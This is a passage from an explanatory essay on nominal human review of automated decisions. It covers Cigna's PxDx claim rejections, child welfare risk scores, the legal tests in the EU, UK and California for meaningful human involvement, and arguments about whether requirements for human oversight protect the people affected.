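This is strong evidence that people did better with the algorithm than without it. The evidence that they did better than the algorithm alone is weaker, because letting it decide by itself was legally and practically impossible, and Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done. They conclude that the teams using the algorithm probably outperformed the algorithm alone.

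People who have additional information may not use it well. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after a similar tool was introduced there. Caseworkers took notice of very high and very low scores but largely disregarded those in between. When a score contradicted their own view, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

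The caseworkers' objection describes a real limitation of the tool, the same one that made the Allegheny workers valuable. But caseworkers could also use it as an excuse to dismiss any inconvenient score, and the transcripts don't show how often the caseworkers were right. To find out, a county would have to record what its staff decided before and after they saw the score, and what happened to the child.

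It would also have to repeat the exercise as its staff changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool came into use, who have never assessed a family without a score, would have noticed that the scores were wrong.

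## Insurance claims rejected under a doctor's signature

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, reportedly signed rejections prepared by software without opening the patient's file, whereas the call workers in Allegheny County could open a family's records before they accepted a risk score. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, describes the practice using internal documents and interviews with former employees. If this account is right, the doctors' involvement was nominal.

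### How PxDx worked

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who advised insurers on saving money, listed certain tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna would cover them. Software compared each claim with the list. If the diagnosis matched, Cigna paid automatically. Otherwise, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signed the rejection.

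The doctors signed the rejections in batches. "We literally click and submit," one of them told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Two other former Cigna doctors complained that the claims marked for rejection lacked basic facts such as the patient's gender.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose blood test in 2021 confirmed that vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, telling him in a letter signed by a medical director that the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

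According to patients who later sued, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Anyone who read that promise and then saw a doctor's name on the letter would naturally conclude that the doctor had considered the claim. A letter that names only a doctor leaves out the software, so it isn't even a hybrid attribution. This single case can't show how often PxDx wrongly rejected claims.

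### A hundred hours of review

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Together, these figures give the total time:

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Both numbers come from Cigna's internal documents. Cigna has since called the 1.2 seconds inaccurate but has not published another figure, and no court has ruled on either number. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact time. If the doctors had spent ten times as long, they would still have spent only 12 seconds per claim. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 78 doctors over the two months.

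Three medical directors signed at least 264,000 of the rejections. The one who signed van Terheyden's letter signed 121,000 of them, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the reported pace.

The savings on each claim were too small to pay for a careful review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to reject about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, which would save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that rejecting a claim after the usual review by a nurse and a medical director can cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 per claim, that review would have cost more than $3.5 million. Cigna added the test to the list, although it had predicted "a negative customer experience" in its own presentation.

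### Cigna's reply

When the reporters asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna said that description was incorrect. Cigna (2023) also issued a press release that July, and *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* gives eight points in the company's defence.

Cigna describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that helps it pay doctors faster. The software matches billing codes to the diagnoses in Cigna's published coverage policies, which Cigna says involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. It covers only about 50 cheap tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes as grounds for a vitamin D test. Cigna also says that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, use similar processes without offering doctors a discussion, whereas its own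 medical directors review the mismatched claims and are available to talk to the patient's doctor. ProPublica disputes the comparison, reporting that the public system stops wrongly coded claims but does not reject any on medical grounds.

The other points concern the harm to patients. Patients have already had treatment by the time Cigna reviews the claim, so nobody is refused care. Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically, and PxDx rejections make up less than 1% of all its claims. A doctor can resubmit a rejected claim with an updated code or appeal. Most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for the rejected service. Finally, Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that medical directors have no incentive to reject claims.

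If these points are accurate, the harm was smaller than the number of rejections suggests, but they don't show whether the doctors examined anything. The 94% is also easy to misread. It measures how often the software found a match, not how often a doctor looked at a mismatch and decided to pay anyway.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) repeated that PxDx is not an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, because it is a fixed procedure for comparing codes. Cigna's denial that it is AI is more defensible. The difference hardly matters to a patient, since a fixed list can fail to account for her circumstances as easily as a neural network can.

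In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could approve the rejection if they agreed with it. This contradicts Muney's account. But Cigna's description doesn't mention the patient's medical record, so even by its account the doctors saw little that the software had not already used. That information might let a doctor notice a fault in the matching, but would tell her little about the patient.

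### What the courts have decided

Six patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which of their claims could continue. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and considers only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

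Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because the patients alleged that doctors used PxDx to reject claims. Drozd disagreed. He held that requiring a medical director's decision in a plan does not mean an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also noted that, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a doctor allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. But he dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

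Drozd did consider evidence on one question, whether PxDx had handled all six patients' claims, and he sided with Cigna. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx rejection produces a separate letter and that no such letter existed for three of the patients. The patients offered nothing to contradict her, so Drozd concluded that PxDx had not handled those three patients' claims. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first plaintiff named in the case.

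| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Doctors rejected over 300,000 claims in two months | Reported from internal documents; no court finding |
| They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each | Reported from internal documents; Cigna disputes it |
| They did not open patients' files | Reported by former employees and alleged in court; not decided |
| Letting software decide breaks a promise that a medical director will | Ruled in 2025, on the assumption that the allegations are true |
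| PxDx rejected the claims of all six patients | Found to be untrue for three of them |

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed giving the patients until October 29, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone in the same position, and Cigna until January 11, 2027 to respond. The trial was set for November 30, 2027.

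Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) lists a similar case in Connecticut. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss it. Lawyers in the two cases agreed to question Cigna's witnesses jointly, with one session planned for October 2026. The documents and testimony may show how the doctors worked, but at the end of 2026 the central allegations remain unproven.

### How to recognise nominal review

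A company can honestly report that a doctor approved every decision even if the doctor had no practical chance of changing one. To tell real review from nominal review, an outsider needs to know about the conditions in which the reviewer works and the results she produces:

| | Evidence of real review | PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| **Time per case** | Enough to read the relevant facts | 1.2 seconds, according to ProPublica; disputed |
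| **Access to the file** | The reviewer can open it and does | Not opened, according to former employees |
| **Authority** | She can change the result herself | Cigna says doctors approved rejections only if they agreed |
| **Incentives** | Careful work does not count against her | Monthly scorecards showed how fast doctors cleared claims |
| **Override rate** | She changes some results, mostly for the better | Not published |
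| **Planted errors** | She catches most of them | No test reported |

The first four conditions matter most in combination. Cigna's doctors may have had full authority to pay a claim, but that authority was of little use if they had no time to find out which claims should be paid. More time would not have helped much either if they could see only the codes.

Cigna's assurance about incentives may be true, but a doctor who earns nothing extra for rejecting claims may still know that her employer tracks her speed. When the software has already marked a claim for rejection, signing is faster than opening the file or explaining why Cigna should pay. Rewarding speed therefore favours rejection, even if nobody asks for more rejections.

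### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

A reviewer who almost never changes the software's output may not be checking it, or the output may rarely need changing. A high override rate doesn't prove that review is useful either, since Sele and Chugunova's participants made many changes and their accuracy fell.

Suppose that software marks 1,000 claims for rejection and that a doctor overrides it on 10 of them. Her override rate is 1% in each of these cases:

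| | Claims the software wrongly marked | Wrong rejections she reversed | Right rejections she reversed | Final mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good software, careful doctor** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Poor software, hurried doctor** | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| **Mediocre software, doctor picking at random** | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

If an insurer published only the 1% figure, readers could not tell which of these doctors it described. They would also need to know how many of the rejections were wrong.

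Appeals don't show how many rejections were wrong overall, because patients choose which rejections to appeal and are more likely to do so when they have a good case. In a later article, ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a committee of the US House of Representatives, had written to Cigna about a reversal rate of about 80% for prior authorizations, in which the insurer decides before the treatment whether it will pay. That figure doesn't mean that 80% of all prior authorization rejections were wrong, and it is even weaker evidence about PxDx. An insurer could get a better estimate by having independent doctors read the full files for a random sample of rejections, including those that nobody appealed.

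The insurer can test the doctor more directly by planting errors. It marks some claims for rejection that it knows it should pay, and counts how many she catches. If she catches none of 50, her true detection rate is probably below about 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The insurer should also include claims that clearly should be rejected, because otherwise a doctor who reversed every rejection would get a perfect score.

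The type of error also matters, because a valid code that the software has misread tests whether the doctor is paying attention, while a claim that looks unjustified until she reads the patient's history tests whether she opens the file. Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the insurer would have to plant errors regularly and without warning. It would also have to remove them before sending any letters. The software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind.

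### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely control. As a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

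Cigna's medical directors resemble those operators in some ways. Muney's team created the list, and a former official who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that the legal department had approved it. Other people at Cigna decided to add the nerve test and to track the doctors' speed. Patients knew nothing about these people. The letters they received carried a medical director's name, and ProPublica published the names of three directors and how many claims each had rejected.

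The comparison is imperfect. An operator in an emergency has minutes to make sense of misleading instruments, but the medical directors signed rejections month after month and knew how they were doing it. They were licensed doctors who, if Cigna's description is accurate, could have declined to approve a rejection. They deserve some of the blame. The blame also did not stay with them, since the patients' lawsuits target Cigna and not the doctors.

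A doctor's signature can also obscure who is responsible. Cigna argued in court that doctors had made the decisions, as its plans and California law required, and cited their involvement as evidence. A doctor accused of carelessness could reply that she had only approved what the system produced. Cigna could have avoided much of this confusion by explaining in a letter that the claim did not match its list, and by stating who was responsible for the list and what the doctor had looked at before signing.

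### Did the signature make patients accept the rejections?

The evidence about PxDx concerns how little the doctors reviewed. Neither ProPublica's investigation nor the court filings establish whether the doctors' signatures persuaded patients. Cigna had a reason to obtain the signatures even if they reassured nobody, because many states require a doctor to review medical rejections.

Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% would contest a PxDx rejection, and PBS News Hour reported that customers appealed only about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that American insurers issued in 2021. Patients who didn't appeal did not necessarily agree with the decision. Some never received a bill, and others may have decided that an appeal over a few hundred dollars was not worth the trouble. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that insurers know when "patients will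 grumble but still write a check".

Anecdotes suggest that a doctor's signature does not always reassure patients. Van Terheyden became suspicious because his letter was so vague, even though a doctor had signed it. In *Permission to Pay* (2023), a news report on health insurance, another Cigna customer recalled that her rejection letters had begun to feel almost robotic and that her husband had guessed a computer was writing them. But reporters look for people with complaints, and a patient who trusted the signature would have had no reason to contact one. Patients' suspicions can also be mistaken, as they were for the three plaintiffs whose claims never went through PxDx.

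In the closest experimental evidence, from Yalcin and colleagues, rejected applicants rated a company about the same whether a human or an algorithm had turned them down. This suggests that a doctor's name does little to make a rejection more welcome. However, a patient could resent Cigna just as much and still see no point in arguing with a doctor about medicine. That possibility is harder to dismiss because Reis and colleagues found that people considered medical advice more reliable when they thought it came from a doctor alone.

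Merely naming the software might not change much. One plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, alleged that a 2016 rejection letter indicated the use of PxDx, but that he learned of the practice only from ProPublica's article in 2023. Cigna denies sending him that letter. Even if Cigna did send it, most patients would not have known what "PxDx" meant.

An insurer or regulator could test the effect of the signature by keeping it on every rejection letter and adding to a random half a plain account of what the software and the doctor had done. If 5% of patients appealed after the ordinary letter and 6% after the fuller one, about 8,000 letters of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. Cigna's doctors signed that many rejections in a few days, at the rate ProPublica reported. The insurer should also compare how many appeals succeeded, because a rise in successful appeals would mean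 that the ordinary letter had led patients to give up claims they should have won.

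## Legal tests of whether human involvement is real

Some laws treat a decision differently if a human took part in it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated means. The best-known rule today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan.

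A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. It must also tell her that the decision is automated and give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

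These duties apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, which gives companies a reason to involve an employee. If any involvement were enough, they would also have a reason to choose the cheapest kind. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would need about 16,700 hours of staff time to spend ten minutes on each, but fewer than 280 hours to spend ten seconds on each.

A nominal reviewer could leave applicants worse off than an openly automated decision would. If an algorithm alone rejects an applicant, she can usually ask for a human to review her case. She would lose that right if an employee had clicked "confirm" without reading her application and the click counted as human involvement.

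### What European regulators count as a token human

Article 22 does not define how much human involvement is enough. Under the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the EU data protection authorities' Article 29 Working Party, a company cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

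These conditions exclude an employee who isn't allowed to depart from the software's answer. They also seem to exclude doctors who never open a patient's file, which is how former employees described doctors using Cigna's PxDx system. The guidelines are less clear about a reviewer who has the file and the authority but is always in a hurry, and they don't require anyone to check whether she catches mistakes.

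Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's employees had played a real part in closing the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had investigated the drivers. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this, noting that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided that Uber had not shown the employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic. Requiring two employees to agree therefore doesn't prove that human involvement is real, because both can approve a result without checking it carefully.

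In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. Because the authority considered the decisions fully automated, the case doesn't show how thorough a review must be, but the size of the fine gives other companies a strong reason to add a reviewer.

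The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, the new version would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with rules on when companies may make them. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. An official opinion on the proposal recommends keeping the prohibition in principle on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, warns that human intervention could become "a formal rather than meaningful safeguard".

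The proposal was not yet law in December 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the EU's member states agreed on their position on 21 October. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. If the proposal passes, companies will have less reason to pay someone to click "confirm" before a decision, but people will depend more on the employee who handles complaints afterwards, whose involvement can also be nominal.

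### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

A company can also add a human by leaving the final decision to another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman known in court as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

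If a court accepted that argument, OQ might not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the lender generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

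The Court of Justice of the EU looked at how much the credit score determined the result, which is harder to disguise than who signed the decision letter. A credit agency is still subject to Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank employee makes the final decision, as long as the employee nearly always follows the score.

However, bank staff might study every application carefully and still reject most people with low scores, because those people often fail to repay. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

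A broad reading of the ruling would therefore cover some banks whose employees do real work. That mistake is less serious for the applicant than the opposite one, since she gains a right to an explanation and still benefits from the employee's review. It is more serious for the agency, which is not allowed to produce the score unless an exception applies.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

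The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of people from their personal data. A government minister can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement.

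The Act also gives companies less reason to add a token human. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Since 5 February 2026, companies have been able to automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Adding a human before the decision now saves a company only from having to provide these safeguards.

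The incentive to add a nominal human reviewer remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, because the Act still prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind unless special conditions apply. An insurer that judges medical claims may therefore gain more from a nominal reviewer than a shop that offers credit would.

A different part of the same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If an official could have looked at a case but never did, the decision would seem not to count as entirely automated.

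The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the main test in more detail in a draft of its guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision when she can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
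- take the relevant data and factors into account.

She should do this for every decision, and the company should keep a record of her involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. A personnel manager's involvement does count, for example, if she reviews the data from an automatic time clock before deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. A company therefore can't check one case in a hundred and describe them all as reviewed. But if it responds by spending a few seconds on every case, its reviewers may catch fewer mistakes than if they had concentrated on the doubtful ones. The draft does not require the company to review every case, since the company can treat the cases nobody reviews as automated and provide the safeguards.

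The ICO also said in 2019 that reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated if they routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). The second condition matters because frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that a reviewer has not assessed the output. The ICO added that reviewers must be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding the software.

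The new guidance may still change. The ICO opened a consultation on it in March 2026, and it will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In November the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Companies apparently need the help, as the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that participants in the regulator's discussions about recruitment named ensuring and demonstrating that involvement was not tokenistic as a key challenge.

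### Oversight and disclosure in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for health insurance. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that a human can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

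A lender can't escape these duties by adding an employee, since the Act requires human oversight anyway. But the lender has another reason to exaggerate the employee's role, because the high-risk rules exempt some AI that only prepares a decision or otherwise doesn't materially influence it. This exemption never covers systems that profile people.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about what the overseer is able to do. A developer can provide a clear explanation and an override button, but a lender can still give its staff too many cases to use either. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

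These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but amendments postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and AI built into certain regulated products has until 2028.

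Under Article 50(4), anyone who publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, the political deal on the amendments did not change that date.

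Under this exemption, a publisher does not have to mention the AI if a human has reviewed the text. Readers would then not be told that the text is the joint work of a human and an AI. Publishers have a reason to want the exemption because labels that mention AI tend to lower readers' ratings.

The article does not specify how thorough the review must be. CNET's editors would probably have met the review requirement for any stories the article covered, even though they missed many errors. The requirement of editorial responsibility may matter more. Newspaper readers don't usually know how carefully editors check each story, but they know whom to blame for a false one. The exemption treats reviewed AI text the same way.

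### California's rule for insurance decisions

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, also known as SB 1120, took effect in January 2025 and deals with decisions of the kind PxDx produced. Under the Act, no "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so. She must consider the recommendation of the patient's own provider, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances.

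California had already required a clinician for these decisions. The new law is more specific about what the clinician must consider, so an insurer can't comply by showing her only a billing code and a diagnosis code. Its wording about software is also broad enough that no one has to decide whether a fixed list of codes is AI. However, the law sets no minimum time for a review, and it doesn't cover the many large employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, because federal law largely shields their plans from state insurance rules.

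California has separate privacy rules on automated decisions in other areas, and Rijo reports that the duties under them begin on 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts under those rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

The main tests compare as follows:

| Rule | What it takes for the human to count | Position in December 2026 |
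|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Authority and competence to change the decision, and attention to all relevant data | Applies; amendments under negotiation |
| **SCHUFA ruling** | The decision must not draw strongly on the score | Applies |
| **UK Act** | "Meaningful" involvement | Applies; detailed guidance still in draft |
| **AI Act, Article 14** | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Starts in December 2027 or 2028 |
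| **AI Act, Article 50(4)** | Review or editorial control, with someone responsible for the text | Applies |
| **California's SB 1120** | A qualified clinician who considers the patient's history and circumstances | Applies |

None of these rules explicitly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that this omission undermines the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. His argument can be set out like this:

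1. Governments rely on human oversight to prevent the harm that their algorithms might do.
2. Oversight prevents harm only if people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
3. People often cannot do this.
4. So requiring oversight often fails to prevent the harm.
5. The requirement still makes flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use.
6. It also lets agencies and the companies that sell algorithms shift responsibility to the person overseeing them.

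If all of this is right, requiring human involvement can be worse than having no requirement, because a government that could not point to an official "in the loop" might have had to fix or abandon the algorithm.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. People who adjust an algorithm's predictions often make them worse, but call workers in Allegheny County caught many of the errors in a faulty risk score. The first finding is enough to support Green's case against treating oversight as a general solution, but it doesn't show that a particular agency's reviewers are useless, especially if they have information that the algorithm lacks.

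The fifth premise is harder to test, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without the requirement. It is also mainly about officials and lawmakers. Experiments in which a human reviewer fails to reassure customers don't refute it, because the same reviewer may still reassure a minister.

An agency can try to blame its staff, but people may still sue the organisation, as Cigna's patients did. Even so, an official who overrides an algorithm and turns out to be wrong may find it harder to defend herself than one who followed it, which gives her a reason to follow it even when she has doubts.

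Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review and approve the proposal democratically. This suits governments better than private companies, since an insurer does not normally ask the public to approve its software. A regulator could still require the same evidence from an insurer.

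### Can better rules answer Green?

Reviewers may fail because organisations give them poor conditions, and they might do much better with training, time, access to the files and protection from punishment. The AI Act and the ICO's draft guidance both take this approach, and the Allegheny workers show that it can succeed. But training doesn't help when the file lacks the facts a reviewer needs, and a reviewer who is worse at the task than the software may remain worse even after training on automation bias. Good conditions also cost money, and the organisation may have bought the software to cut costs.

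Another reply is to keep the requirement for human involvement but demand proof that it works. An insurer could test whether its doctors catch planted errors, and a regulator could refuse to count reviewers who don't improve decisions. This accepts much of Green's criticism, since he also wants evidence before an agency relies on oversight. Proof would be hardest to get where nobody learns the right answer. For example, a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

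The reply furthest from Green's position is that accuracy isn't the only reason to want a human involved. A person who has lost her job or her benefits may want someone to listen to her, explain the decision and answer for it. She may also have a reason for an exception that no rule anticipated. Human involvement can be worth having for these reasons even if the human makes slightly more mistakes than the algorithm.

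This reason for valuing humans supports some kinds of involvement much better than others. An employee who hears an appeal can listen and explain, but one who approves a thousand results without looking at them does neither. A government that values humans for this reason might let an accurate algorithm make the first decision openly and spend the money it saves on good appeals. The UK's new rules allow something like this for most decisions. But few people appeal, as the low rates among American insurance customers suggest, and the rest would depend entirely on the algorithm.

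### When a human only appears to take part

In *Strange Loops* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser distinguish whether a human controls a decision from whether one appears to. A system may seem to involve human judgment when it doesn't, which they call "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design that imitates an older object, like the shutter sound on a phone's camera. In "faux automation", by contrast, a service seems automatic but depends on hidden workers.

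They argue that such mismatches make it harder for people to decide how to deal with a system. For example, a loan applicant who expects a person to read her form may carefully explain why she once missed a payment. If only software processes the form, she would have done better to check her credit record for errors. With faux automation, someone might tell a chatbot a secret she would not have told the stranger typing its answers.

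The mismatch also affects voters, who can't sensibly decide how much automation they want in courts or hospitals if they can't tell how much there already is.

This objection applies even if the software is more accurate than any reviewer. Green's concern about harmful mistakes would then be much weaker, but people who think a human considered their case would still be wrong about how to respond to it. Rules that test only whether a human took part leave some of this problem unsolved, because that person may have done much less than people assume.

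### A truthful label on a ten-second review

Suppose a clinic's software judges from a photograph that a mole is harmless. A dermatologist looks at the photograph and the result for ten seconds, then approves the result. The patient receives it labeled "Reviewed by a doctor". The label is true, but it could still mislead her.

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people communicate more than their words literally mean, because listeners assume a speaker mentions things for a reason. The patient will assume the clinic mentions the doctor because her review makes the result more trustworthy. If it doesn't, the clinic has given the patient a false belief.

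Ten seconds may be enough, though, because dermatologists recognise many harmless moles at a glance, and few patients would feel cheated because an expert worked quickly. Suppose the software wrongly clears 20 of every 1,000 moles. If the dermatologist catches 12 of those, the risk of a false all-clear falls from 2% to 0.8%, and the label tells patients something true and important. If she catches only one, the risk falls to 1.9%, and a patient who skips a second opinion because a doctor was involved is relying on a check that rarely catches an error. The label and the time spent are the same in both cases, so neither shows whether the label misleads.

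Whether the label is misleading also depends on what the patient wanted from the doctor. If three of her relatives have had melanoma, she may have wanted someone to consider that, but the dermatologist saw only the photograph. For her, the label is misleading even if the ten-second look catches most of the software's mistakes.

The tests for automated decisions may not help her, because Article 22 covers decisions about people and the clinic has given her advice that she is free to ignore. Consumer law is more relevant. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company's overall presentation can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct", if it is likely to deceive an average consumer and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. American regulators similarly consider how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim.

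The clinic could fairly defend leaving out the dermatologist's name or where she trained by saying that no label can describe everything and that patients are free to ask. That defence is weaker for the length and content of the review, because the clinic knows both and the label gives patients no reason to ask. The clinic could test what patients assume by showing some of them the label and asking what they think the doctor looked at. If most answer that she read their medical history, the clinic has good evidence that its label, though true, creates a false belief.

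It could then write: "A dermatologist looked at your photograph and agreed with the software. She did not see your medical history." Some patients might trust this result less, but the one with three affected relatives would know to mention them.
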